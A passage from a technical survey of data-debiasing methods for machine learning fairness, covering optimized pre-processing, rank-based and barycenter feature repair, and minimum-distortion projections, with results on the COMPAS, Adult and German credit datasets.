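| Label changes from did not reoffend to reoffended | 10,000 |

They squared the feature costs before adding them. With a limit of 0.5, a change with a cost of 10,000 can affect at most one person in 20,000, so the changes in the last two rows are almost banned.

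With the individual limit at 0.25, the solver found no solution when the group limit, ε, was about 0.2 or lower. When ε was above 0.59, the original data already satisfied the group limit and needed no change. Between those values, the smallest achievable KL divergence varied smoothly with ε. The main results used an individual limit of 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, which gave a KL divergence of 0.021 nats.

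| Group | Recorded reoffending rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 0.593 | 0.404 |
| White men | 0.430 | 0.404 |
| African-American women | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| White women | 0.367 | 0.367 |

The solution changes the data only as much as the group limit requires. White women have the lowest reoffending rate, and both groups of men end up 10 percent above it, exactly the limit. To reach these rates, the mapping removes the reoffending label from almost a third of the African-American men who had one, compared with 6 percent of the white men who did.

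The KL divergence of 0.021 barely reflects this, partly because it covers the features and the label but not the group. Among African-American men, the change in the label rate alone amounts to 0.072 nats, more than three times that figure.

Debiasing changed features as well as labels. Among young African-American men recorded as reoffending, the second most common change was a move from the under-25 category to the 25–45 category. Changes to features also raised the reoffending rate of white men aged 25–45 with one to three prior crimes, by moving people already labelled as reoffenders into that group. The rate rose even though the distortion costs all but ruled out giving anyone a new reoffending label.

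The cost table also determined the direction of the correction. It almost never allowed the mapping to add reoffending labels, so the mapping had to close the gap by removing them, and the changed file understates how common reoffending was. With a different table, the mapping could have kept the overall rate steady by also adding false reoffending labels to other people, which many would consider worse.

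The stated costs do not quite fit the results. At a cost of 2 and a limit of 0.5, the mapping could erase at most a quarter of the reoffending labels of any type of person, so the rate for African-American men could fall only to 0.445, well above the reported 0.404. A cost of 1 would allow the reported rate. With a limit of 0.25, a cost of 1 would also make the problem infeasible below an ε of about 0.21, close to the reported 0.2, whereas a cost of 2 would make it infeasible below about 0.41. The experiment therefore probably used a cost of 1. The point at which no change is needed shows a smaller mismatch, since the rates in the table put it at 0.62 instead of 0.59. These mismatches do not undermine the method, but the results depend strongly on a single entry in the cost table.

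### Adult, and the classifiers trained on changed data

For Adult, the features were age in decades and education in years, and the label was high or low income. The target for each group's rate of high incomes was the overall rate in the original data, and the authors allowed a difference of 15 percent. They acknowledge that this target could perpetuate existing bias, and say that how to choose a fairer one is largely an open question.

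Here they capped the probability of a person's income falling from high to low at 0.1, and the probability of their age moving by a decade at 0.05. They ruled out larger changes in age, any reduction in education and any increase in education of more than a year. The resulting total variation over features and label was only 0.007 (the paper reports 0.014 because it omits the factor of one half). The mapping raised the share of high incomes most for educated older women and for younger women with eight years of schooling, and lowered men's shares by much less.

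In this experiment, δ was zero for raising someone's income from low to high if their age and education stayed the same. A false high income is as inaccurate as a false low one, so δ reflects a judgement about which errors would hurt the person rather than how inaccurate the record is. That may be reasonable for data used to decide who gets credit, but low individual distortion by this measure does not mean that the records are accurate.

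In the published version of the paper, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues used race alone as the protected attribute for COMPAS and gender alone for Adult. They set ε to 0.05 or 0.1 and trained logistic regression and random forest classifiers. For COMPAS, the individual limits were 0.4 for African-American people and 0.3 for white people, so the method could alter African-American people's records more. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

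The classifiers' group differences fell close to the chosen ε on both datasets, but accuracy dropped somewhat. For logistic regression, the plotted AUCs range from about 0.675 to 0.715 on COMPAS and from 0.76 to 0.82 on Adult, so AUC fell by at most a few hundredths. Dropping the protected attribute left much of the discrimination in place on COMPAS but reduced it considerably on Adult.

Learned Fair Representations, the prototype method described earlier, did better on COMPAS, where it reduced discrimination while keeping a higher AUC. On Adult it reduced discrimination only slightly at its recommended settings. The NIPS reviewers thought the comparison inconclusive because neither method had been tuned, and one considered the losses in AUC large enough to question the new method's practicality. The authors do not claim to outperform the older method, since different settings would give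 each method a different balance between accuracy and discrimination. They suggest that their method loses accuracy because it must keep the original variables and limit changes to each record, and that looser limits would recover some of it. The experiment suggests that the method can bring group differences near a chosen level while limiting changes to each record, but that those limits make accuracy harder to preserve.

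### Who sets the costs

The authors chose the costs "to be reasonable to our judgment" and say they did not select them to improve the results. They leave practitioners to set the values. They recommend consulting domain experts, stakeholders and the law about the group limit, but give no comparable procedure for the costs. One reviewer asked for guidelines or defaults, and another asked how sensitive the results were to these choices.

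Boswell and Prakash (2020), in *On the Fairness of 'Fake' Data in Legal AI*, apply this concern to courts. They object that the paper gives no guidance on choosing c, and that whoever implements the method could set it without legal oversight. They give the example of a defendant whose case depends on his previous convictions. A model trained on the altered data would assess him by comparison with cases whose conviction counts never existed. They prefer methods that change the training procedure or the model's outputs and leave the records unchanged.

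An analyst could partly answer this objection by forbidding any change to convictions, but the COMPAS experiment let the number of prior crimes move by one category for a penalty of 1, the lowest in the table. The complaint about oversight is harder to answer, because someone still has to decide which changes to forbid.

Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, discuss the related problem of how to measure whether two people are similar enough to deserve similar treatment. They suggest that a regulator could impose the measure or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. The same approach would suit δ. Publishing the cost table at least lets outsiders dispute it, and the mismatch in the COMPAS results came to light only because the costs were published.

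### When the limits conflict

Leaving the data alone always satisfies the individual limits, and the random redraw always satisfies the group limit, but it can be impossible to meet both kinds of limit together, as it was in the COMPAS experiment. Reviewers asked for conditions that would guarantee a solution. In the published paper, Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that a solution may not exist but give no such conditions. In a short note on their software, which has the same title as the paper, they explain that the program first checks whether the chosen limits are feasible. If they aren't, the practitioner has to relax one of them.

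In simple cases the boundary is easy to calculate. With a cost of 1 per label change, a limit of c lets the lender reduce group A's approval rate to 0.6 − 0.6c and raise group B's to 0.4 + 0.6c. Meeting the four-fifths threshold requires a c of about 0.074, and exact parity requires about 0.167. Raising the ratio of approval rates from 0.8 to 1 accounts for more than half of the individual distortion needed for parity.

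*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) studies a similar tradeoff for a classifier that is already fixed. Its "distortion" is the expected error of the classifier's predictions, and its group difference compares people who have the same true outcome. The paper proves that the lowest reachable group difference falls as the error limit is relaxed, until it reaches zero, and that no solution exists if the limit is below some minimum. The curve is convex, so relaxing a tight limit by a small amount reduces the group difference more than relaxing a loose one by the same amount. These results do not carry over directly to changes in records, but they are a reason to plot the whole curve before choosing a pair of limits.

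The amount of distortion needed to make a dataset fair depends partly on the dataset itself, since a larger gap between groups takes more changes to close. But it also depends on the penalties assigned to different changes.

### Discrete data and the number of combinations

The method works only with categorical data, and the mapping needs a probability for every pair of old and new records. As the authors coded COMPAS, it has 144 combinations of group, features and label, and each can change into any of 36 combinations of features and label, which makes 5,184 probabilities. The authors report that their experiments ran in minutes on a laptop. Ten more yes-or-no features would multiply the number of probabilities by about a million.

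Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, consider this growth the main obstacle to using the method on large datasets. They used a version of COMPAS with about 10¹¹ possible combinations, for which they describe some earlier approaches as infeasible. Their alternative finds the distribution closest in KL divergence to a chosen starting distribution, subject to constraints on the averages, and then generates new records from it. This requires only one unknown per attribute. Because the new records do not correspond to particular people, their method has no equivalent of Calmon's individual limits. They also have to divide continuous features into bands, and note that finer bands make the problem larger while coarser ones make it less accurate.

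More combinations also require more data. The solver works from the proportions in a sample, so the group limit holds only approximately for the wider population. The published version of the paper gives an error of the order of √((m/n) ln(1 + n/m)) for m combinations and n records, while the first version treated m as a constant. For 144 combinations and 5,000 records the expression is about 0.3, three times the ε of 0.1 in the experiment. It leaves out unknown constants and describes a worst case, so the real error may be much smaller. The individual limits don't have this problem, because they depend only on the mapping.

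### New applicants have no labels

The method also has to transform new applicants, whose labels don't exist yet. Calmon and colleagues therefore average the mapping over the labels that such a person might have:

$$M(x'\mid s,x)=\sum_{y,y'}M(x',y'\mid s,x,y)\,P(Y=y\mid S=s,X=x)$$

The limit on a new applicant's expected distortion becomes the same kind of average. If c does not depend on the label, the limit does not change.

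In the loan example with a limit of 1/3, one in six high scorers from group A would enter the lender's model with a low score. Chance alone would decide which ones, so two applicants with identical records could receive different decisions. The lender would need to know each applicant's group to apply the mapping. The authors concede that a model which uses the group may count as disparate treatment, the legal term for basing decisions on a protected attribute. They argue that the purpose and effect are to reduce indirect discrimination.

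If the model is not allowed to use the group as an input, parity in the changed labels no longer guarantees parity in its predictions. To restore the guarantee, the changed label must depend on the group only through the changed features, but this condition makes the optimisation problem non-convex. The paper proposes two workarounds. One changes only the features and keeps the original relation between features and label, so the lender can train on the original data, but there may be no solution within the limits. The other optimises the features and the labels in turn, and can stop at a solution that is not the best.

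*FairRR* (2024) randomises only the labels and trains the classifier on the original features, so new applicants are judged on their real data. But, as with reweighting, a model trained only on the score would still learn the lender's old rule, because most high scorers are still labelled as approved.

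## Full and partial repair of features

Calmon and colleagues' method works only with categories. Feldman and colleagues designed their feature repair for ordered values such as ages and credit scores. It needs no solver for a single feature. The repair can be full or partial.

### Matching values by rank

Full repair starts by finding the rank of a person's value within their own group, meaning the share of the group at or below that value. It then replaces the value with the one at the same rank in a common distribution for all groups. If F_s is the cumulative distribution in group s and F_C is the common one, a value x becomes

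$$x'=F_C^{-1}\big(F_s(x)\big)$$

The value of the common distribution at each rank is the median of the groups' values at that rank. Feldman and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the total Wasserstein distance to the groups, with p = 1. When there are only two groups, any target between them achieves that minimum, because moving the target towards one group moves it equally far from the other. The repair uses the midpoint, so both groups move the same distance.

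The paper illustrates this with invented test scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they have the same rank and both receive 625. The paper puts them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean is nearly the 98th. The Wasserstein distance between the groups, with p = 2, is √(150² + 50²), or about 158 points, and each group moves half that distance, about 79 points.

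The repair keeps everyone's order within their group but not across groups. A woman with 500 is half a standard deviation below her group's mean, so her score falls to 437.5, while a man with the same 500 rises to 625. This makes sense if the test understates men's ability, but otherwise it is unfair to the woman. The repair is based on the assumption that equal ranks mean equal merit. Some real policies are based on a similar assumption. Feldman and colleagues mention the Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. The groups in that case are schools, and which school a student attends correlates with race.

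The method needs ordered values, so unordered categories were dropped from the datasets before repair. Ranks also had to be approximated. The size of the smallest group determines the number of quantile buckets, and each bucket's median stands for everyone in it, so a small group makes the repair coarse for everyone.

Features with few distinct values cause a further difficulty. In the loan example, applicants ranked between the 40th and 60th percentiles of their group have high scores in group A and low scores in group B. The midpoint between high and low is a score that no applicant had. The version of the table with moved scores avoids this problem by changing the scores of five people in each group all the way from one value to the other.

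### Moving part of the way

Geometric partial repair uses a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and moves each value that fraction of the way to its fully repaired value. In terms of the value at each rank u, this is

$$F_{s,\lambda}^{-1}(u)=(1-\lambda)\,F_s^{-1}(u)+\lambda\,F_C^{-1}(u)$$

Feldman and colleagues prove for p = 1 that partial repair moves each group exactly λ times as far as full repair would. The result also holds for p = 2, since both versions compare values at matching ranks. With λ at 0.5, the man with 500 gets 562.5 and the woman with 750 gets 687.5. Each group moves about 40 points, leaving a distance of 79 between them.

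A second version, called combinatorial, moves a value through the list of values that the groups already have at its rank. It never introduces a new value, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group, and the theorem does not apply to it. The two versions gave similar results in the experiments.

The fraction λ therefore sets the distortion precisely, but its effect on fairness depends on how much the groups overlap. In the test-score example, half repair reduces the total variation between men's and women's scores from 0.71 to 0.40. The best possible guess of a person's sex from the score would be wrong 15 percent of the time before the repair and 30 percent after it. Full repair would raise the error rate to that of a coin toss, 50 percent.

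### Results on three datasets

Feldman and colleagues increased λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on three datasets. The smallest, from the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, covered 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, with race as the protected attribute. The other two were the German credit data, where the protected attribute was age (young or old, divided at 25), and the Adult data, where it was gender. The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average of the error rates for positive and negative labels, so guessing scores 50 percent.

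Predictions from all three original datasets had a disparate impact ratio below 0.8, and repair raised it above 0.8 in each case. Accuracy tended to fall as the ratio rose. Full repair reduced accuracy from about 74 to 72 percent on Adult, but from about 72 to 50 percent on the German data, where the model became useless. The suspected cause of this difference is the labels themselves. Some partial repairs also overshot, giving the disadvantaged group a higher rate of positive predictions than the other group.

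For the firefighters, the paper plots the results without stating exact figures. The labels came from applying the 70 percent pass mark to the original scores, and the classifier used the same pass mark. Accuracy therefore starts at 100 percent, and every later error is a candidate whose result changed. These errors measure departure from the old rule, but they can't show whether the repaired scores pick better or worse firefighters, and the paper cautions that the exam may not measure ability perfectly.

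The authors removed Adult's columns of unordered categories before taking the baseline of 74 percent, so the small loss on Adult does not account for any accuracy those columns would have added. When they repaired Adult for gender and race together, using the four combined groups, the loss was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for gender or race alone. They attribute this partly to the size of the dataset.

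On Adult and the German data, some partially repaired version gave higher accuracy than three earlier methods at any given level of fairness. Part of that advantage may come from the classifiers. Even on unrepaired data, the logistic regression used in the repair experiments was much fairer and more accurate than the earlier study's baseline logistic regression, perhaps because it gave both labels equal weight.

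### Repairing several features together

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, which can miss differences in how the features combine. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has high debt. In group A the same people have both, while in group B nobody has both. Each feature has the same distribution in the two groups, so the repair changes nothing, but anyone who sees both features can always tell which group a person belongs to.

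del Barrio and colleagues repair all the features at once by moving the groups to their barycenter. This is the distribution ν that minimises

$$\pi_A\,W_2^2(\mu_A,\nu)+\pi_B\,W_2^2(\mu_B,\nu)$$

where μ_A and μ_B are the groups' feature distributions, π_A and π_B are their shares of the population, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance with p = 2. The authors justify this target with a theorem that limits the extra prediction error by the distance the groups move. For one feature and two equal groups, it is the same midpoint as before. When the groups are unequal, the larger one moves less. If 80 percent of people belong to A, then A moves a fifth of the way to B's original position and B moves four-fifths of the way to A's.

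People described by several features have no natural ranking, so the method matches them by distance. It calculates the squared distance between every member of A and every member of B, then finds the matching with the smallest total squared distance. It moves both members of each matched pair to the average of their positions, weighted by the groups' shares.

Groups of equal size can be matched one to one. When the sizes differ, some people have to be matched with fractions of several others. In the paper's example, with four people in one group and seven in the other, the best matching has ten pairs. Giving each person the average of their matched positions leaves the two repaired groups slightly different. Splitting each person into weighted copies, one for each match, makes the repaired groups identical but turns 11 records into 20.

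The repair was tested on the Adult dataset, using five numerical features and gender as the protected attribute. Two models were trained on 27,325 unrepaired records, and then only the 2,500 test records were repaired. The results therefore apply to models that are trained on unrepaired data and then given repaired inputs. Retraining on repaired data could give different figures.

| Test data | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
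|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Together, averaged positions | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Together, split records | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Splitting records gave parity in both models, with 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 0.9 to 1.1. It barely raised the logistic regression's error but raised the random forest's by 3.7 percentage points. Averaging positions did worse than repairing each feature separately, so the benefit on this dataset came from splitting the records, not simply from treating the features together.

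Barycenter repair has since become a test task for new transport algorithms. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) trains a logistic regression on the repaired data and finds that most of the algorithms it compares make predictions fairer. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) proposes repairing features and labels together by taking the barycenter of their joint distributions. Joint repair also addresses the label gap that feature repair leaves in the training data, but it can create false labels as well as false features.

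### When partial repair hides nothing

Partial repair reduces the Wasserstein distance between the groups in proportion to λ. However, total variation determines how well a model can identify the group, and del Barrio and colleagues show that it may not fall at all. In their counterexample, one group's values spread evenly from K to K + 1 and the other's from −K − 1 to −K. The two ranges have a width of 1 and start 2K + 1 apart. Partial repair reduces that separation to (1 − λ)(2K + 1), and the ranges cannot overlap until it falls below 1. The total variation between the groups is therefore

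$$TV=\min\big(1,\,(1-\lambda)(2K+1)\big)$$

For K = 2, the groups stay perfectly identifiable until the repair is 80 percent complete:

| λ | Group A | Group B | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | −3 to −2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |

At λ = 0.8, every value has moved by 2, but a model that approves everyone above zero still accepts all of A and none of B. This partial repair causes most of the distortion of full repair without reducing the disparity in that model's decisions. The threshold is closer to full repair when K is larger.

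The example is extreme because the groups do not overlap before the repair. The groups' test scores do overlap, and even a modest repair of them makes the groups harder to tell apart. But many features together can separate the groups almost completely even when the groups overlap a good deal on each one, so the problem is more likely than a single-feature example suggests. An analyst can check for it by training a model to predict the group from the partially repaired features.

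### Random repair

To control total variation directly, del Barrio and colleagues propose a random repair, which applies the full repair to each record with probability λ and otherwise leaves the record unchanged. Each group's new distribution is then a mixture of the common distribution and the group's original one. They prove that the total variation between the groups' new distributions is at most 1 − λ.

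After random repair, the total variation between the groups is exactly (1 − λ) times its original value, because the common part of the two mixtures cancels out. In the example with K = 2, random half repair therefore cuts total variation to 0.5, while geometric half repair leaves it at 1. The difference is smaller for the test scores, where the groups overlap. Total variation there is 0.35 after random repair and 0.40 after geometric repair.

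The drawback of random repair is that it changes some records fully and others not at all. At λ = 0.5, one man with a score of 500 may get 625 while another keeps 500. A man with 490 whose score is repaired gets 610 and overtakes the man who kept 500, so random repair also does not preserve the order within a group.

Random and geometric repair distort the data equally if distortion is measured by the average change per record, which is λ times that of full repair under both methods. Random repair distorts the data more if distortion is measured by the average squared change, which gives large changes more weight. The average squared change is λ times that of full repair for the random method and λ² times for the geometric one, so at λ = 0.5 random repair has twice the squared distortion.

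On Adult, the target was the smallest λ at which the confidence interval for the disparate impact ratio reached 0.8, so the estimated ratio may still have been below 0.8.

| Model | Repair | λ needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.30 | 20.7% |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.55 | 21.4% |
| Random forest | Random | 0.50 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.50 | 20.8% |

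Random repair gave the lower error in both models. For the logistic regression, it also needed a much smaller λ, but the squared distortion was roughly equal because 0.55² is about 0.30. For the random forest, both methods needed the same λ, so random repair had about twice the squared distortion. At larger values of λ, geometric repair gave the better ratio. The results favour random repair for accuracy, but they don't show that it achieves a given level of fairness with less change to the data.

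### Repairing records that arrive later

The barycenter repair gives new positions only to the people in the original matching. When new applicants arrive, the analyst has to match everyone again or find a rule that extends the old matching to them.

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, design the repair on a small "research" sample with known groups and then apply it to a much larger archive. Their requirement is also weaker than that of full repair, because features have to be independent of the protected attribute only among people who share some unprotected attribute, such as having a college education. The repair removes differences between male and female graduates, for example, but leaves any difference that arises because one sex has more graduates.

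The method treats each feature separately. It lays an evenly spaced grid over the feature's range, estimates how much of each group belongs at each grid point, and calculates a transport plan from each group to a target midway between the groups. A new record moves at random to one of the two nearest grid points, with the nearer one more likely. The method then draws the record's repaired value at random, using the probabilities in the plan. Two people with identical records can therefore receive different values. The authors suggest that a finer grid could reduce this, because the plan approaches a fixed rule as the grid gets finer.

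The test used simulated data with 500 research records and 5,000 archive records. The measure was the KL divergence between the groups, averaged over both directions. For one of the two features, repair reduced it from 7.5 to 0.09 in the research sample and from 6.3 to 0.39 in the archive. These figures are useful only for comparison with each other. Before repair, the simulated groups are normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart, for which the exact divergence is 0.5 nats, so the estimates of 7.5 and 6.3 are either far too high or on another scale.

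The Adult experiment used 10,000 research records and 35,222 archive records, with gender as the protected attribute and college education as the unprotected one.

| Feature | Research, before | After | Archive, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Hours worked per week | 2.70 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.37 |

The repair transferred well to the archive for hours, but removed less than half of the difference in age there. Langbridge and colleagues note that before repair, the archive had less than half the difference found in the research sample, and take this as a sign that the two come from different distributions. Estimation error could explain part of this gap, since the smaller sample also gave the higher figure in the simulation, where both samples came from the same distribution.

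A small research sample may contain very few members of some subgroups. In the simulation, the rarest subgroup makes up 5 percent of the population, or about 25 of the 500 research records. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024), addresses this with a stopping rule. The analyst keeps collecting records from each subgroup until an additional record barely changes the estimate of that subgroup's distribution. Even a rare subgroup then gets enough records to estimate its distribution.

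*A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) extends the matching to new records with a fixed rule instead of random draws. The rule gives each new record the repaired value of one of the original records, then smooths the jumps between neighbouring regions. It preserves cyclical monotonicity, meaning that no exchange of repaired values among any set of records would reduce their total squared movement. With one feature, a higher original value never receives a lower repaired one.

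The new rule's main advantage is speed. With 200 people in each group and 40 new ones in each, it took 0.17 seconds, while recalculating the matching took 7.4. In simulations with five features, only the first was repaired. The disparate impact ratio rose for all three types of model, but none of the average ratios reached 0.8. For logistic regression, the ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.76 and accuracy fell from 82 to 75 percent.

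On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, they repaired only the credit amount. They compared three versions of the rule, including a hybrid that skips smoothing for amounts below 6,000, where the data are dense.

| Disparate impact ratio | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Repair without smoothing | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
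| Repair with smoothing | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hybrid | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Smoothing helped gradient boosting considerably but made the decision tree less fair. Most of the other changes were small compared with the variation between test samples (standard deviations of about 0.1). The test samples averaged only about 19 young applicants, so a few decisions could shift the ratio noticeably.

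De-Diego and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, which ranged from 72 to 76 percent with and without repair. But 70 percent of the applicants have the favourable label, so a model that approved everyone would do almost as well. This imbalance also helps explain why accuracy fell to 50 percent in the earlier experiment on the same data but not in this one. The earlier experiment repaired all the ordered features and counted errors on both labels equally.

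### The need to know each person's group

Like Calmon and colleagues' mapping, all of these repairs depend on a person's group, which can conflict with the law. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), from researchers at the lender Discover Financial Services, says that US credit law rules out methods that explicitly use protected status in training or prediction. It calls both rank-based and barycenter repair unfeasible for lenders. Similarly, in the firefighters' case, the employer discarded the exam results because of their racial impact, and the court found that this was itself disparate treatment of the majority. Feldman and colleagues call this a circularity that any repair has to address.

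European law is more permissive, at least for research. Langbridge and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows organisations to collect sensitive attributes for debiasing. But old archives usually lack these attributes, so the analyst would have to estimate each person's group, and a wrong estimate can shift that person's data in the wrong direction. In the test-score example, if the analyst mistook a man with a score of 500 for a woman, his score would drop to 437.5 instead of rising to 625.

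## The smallest change that makes a dataset fair

Feature repair starts with a procedure, which determines how far the result is from the original data. Debiasing can also start with a fairness condition and search for the closest dataset that meets it. Mathematicians call this a projection, by analogy with finding the point on a wall nearest to someone. Calmon and colleagues' method is a projection with added limits on each record. Without those limits, a simple formula often gives the smallest possible distance, which is a benchmark for any method that aims at the same condition.

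### The minimum in KL divergence

Suppose the condition is parity in the labels, so that group and label must be independent. Every distribution Q that meets it has the form Q(s)Q(y)Q(x | s, y). The KL divergence from the original P then splits into four parts:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=I(S;Y)+D(P_S\,\|\,Q_S)+D(P_Y\,\|\,Q_Y)+E\big[D(P_{X\mid S,Y}\,\|\,Q_{X\mid S,Y})\big]$$

Here I(S;Y) is the mutual information between group and label:

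$$I(S;Y)=\sum_{s,y}P(s,y)\ln\frac{P(s,y)}{P(s)\,P(y)}$$

One part of the distance, I(S;Y), is zero when knowing the group doesn't help predict the label. It depends only on the original data, so no debiasing method can reduce it. The other three parts are never negative, and they are all zero if the changed distribution Q keeps the original group sizes, the original approval rate and the original mix of features within each combination of group and label. The smallest possible distance is therefore I(S;Y), and only one distribution reaches it. Kamiran and Calders' reweighting produces this distribution.

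On the table of 100 applicants, reweighting is therefore the smallest change that reaches parity, at 0.020 nats from the original. Relabelling also reaches parity, but it moves the data more than five times as far.

When the gap g between the groups' approval rates is small, the minimum is approximately

$$I(S;Y)\approx\frac{\pi_A\,\pi_B\,g^2}{2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares and p is the overall approval rate. Halving the gap therefore cuts the minimum to a quarter. Partial fairness is cheap by this measure. Bringing the lender's ratio of approval rates up to 0.8 takes only 0.004 nats, a fifth of what full parity requires.

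### How the fairness condition sets the minimum

Parity compares the groups' rates without regard to why they differ. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44.3 percent of male applicants and 34.6 percent of female applicants in 1973. Women tended to apply to departments with lower acceptance rates, and admissions within departments were slightly biased in their favour. Anyone who considers choice of department a legitimate influence on admission would compare men and women who applied to the same department.

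In general, let Z stand for the permitted features, the ones through which group may legitimately affect the label. The condition is then that group and label are independent among people with the same Z. The smallest KL divergence becomes the conditional mutual information:

$$I(S;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{s,z,y}P(s,z,y)\ln\frac{P(y\mid s,z)}{P(y\mid z)}$$

*OTCLEAN* (Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity to measure how badly a dataset violates the condition, and notes that it equals the KL divergence from the original to P(s,z)P(y | z). Splitting the divergence as before shows that no distribution satisfying the condition is closer to the original.

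For the loan table, the choice of condition has an enormous effect:

| Condition | Smallest KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Label independent of group among people with the same score | 0 |
| Label independent of group | 0.020 |
| Score and label together independent of group | 0.020 |
| Label independent of both group and score | 0.693 |

If the score is a permitted feature, the lender's data already meet the condition, because everyone with the same score gets the same decision. The last row treats the score as an illegitimate influence. Since the score alone determined the original decisions, removing its influence makes every label random with even odds, a distortion of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Other conditions lead to other projections, such as onto distributions where fairness does not reduce accuracy.

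Satisfying one condition can also break another. In the relabelled file, both groups have the same approval rate, so the mutual information between group and approval is zero. But all of B's high scorers are approved, compared with only 25 of A's 30, so the mutual information conditional on the score rises from zero to 0.055 nats. Someone who accepts the score as a fair basis for lending would say that relabelling introduced discrimination.

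Chance contributes to the measured minimum. Even if group and label are unrelated, a sample of n records with two groups and two labels has an average mutual information of about 1/(2n) nats. With 100 well-populated combinations of permitted features and 5,000 records, the conditional mutual information averages about 0.01 nats, half the parity minimum for the loan table. A method that enforces exact independence will also distort the data to remove these chance associations. But if there are so many permitted features that no two records share a combination, the measured minimum is zero however unfair the decisions were, because the sample contains no evidence of dependence.

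### Starting from a distribution that is already fair

The maximum-entropy method of Celis and colleagues minimises the KL divergence from a starting distribution, not from the original data. That starting distribution is a mixture:

$$q=C\,u+(1-C)\,w$$

Here w is a reweighted version of the data in which the groups have equal label rates, and u spreads probability evenly over every possible combination of attributes. The main experiments set C to 0.5, so half the starting probability goes to combinations regardless of whether anyone has them. Among distributions with the chosen average for each attribute, the one that minimises D(p‖q) has the form

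$$p(z)\propto q(z)\,e^{\lambda\cdot z}$$

with one entry of λ for each attribute. Choosing averages close to the original ones pulls the result back towards the data. On Adult, this step reduced the KL divergence from the original from 1.23 to 0.24.

The analyst can also set the average of the protected attribute to one half, giving the groups equal numbers. Celis and colleagues did this in their experiments, where they trained decision trees on simulated files of 10,000 records. These are their results for Adult, with gender as the protected attribute:

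| Data | KL from original | Ratio in labels | Women per man | Ratio in predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Kamiran and Calders' reweighting | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Calmon and colleagues' method | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Maximum entropy was the only one of the three methods to equalise both the label rates and the group sizes. By the four-part formula, with these ratios and Adult's overall rate of 24 percent positive labels, equalising the label rates alone requires a distortion of about 0.025 nats. Equalising the numbers of men and women adds another 0.06, so a method that does both must distort the data more than three times as much as one that only equalises the label rates.

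The reported distances are much larger than these minimums, even for reweighting, which should reach 0.025 exactly. Celis and colleagues gave a probability of about one in ten million to combinations missing from a file, and estimated the distances from simulated samples. Both choices may have inflated the distances, so the reported values are better suited to rough comparison than to precise measurement.

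A dataset's distance from the original also predicted accuracy poorly in these tests. On a small version of COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, Calmon and colleagues' method had a KL divergence of 0.02, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The maximum entropy method had a higher divergence, 0.13, but the classifier's accuracy was 0.65.

### The minimum in Wasserstein distance

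Which method is a projection depends on the distance used. With the earlier costs (1 for changing a score or a label, with group changes not allowed), relabelling achieves parity at the smallest possible Wasserstein distance, 0.10. Reweighting, which is closest in KL divergence, is twice as far from the original in Wasserstein distance.

With these costs, the Wasserstein minimum isn't unique. The lender could refuse ten approved members of A, approve ten refused members of B, or do five of each, all at a distance of 0.10, so the common approval rate could be anything from 40 to 60 percent. KL divergence has its minimum at 50 percent because it penalises a change in the overall rate.

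Relabelling requires false records. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *FairWASP*, wanted to avoid this, since altering customers' or patients' data may be unethical or illegal. Their method, also called FairWASP, changes only how much each record counts. It finds whole-number weights θ_i, adding up to the number of records n, that minimise the Wasserstein distance between the weighted data P_θ and the original:

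$$\min_\theta W(P_\theta,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\le\frac{P_\theta(y\mid s)}{P(y)}\le1+\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }s,y$$

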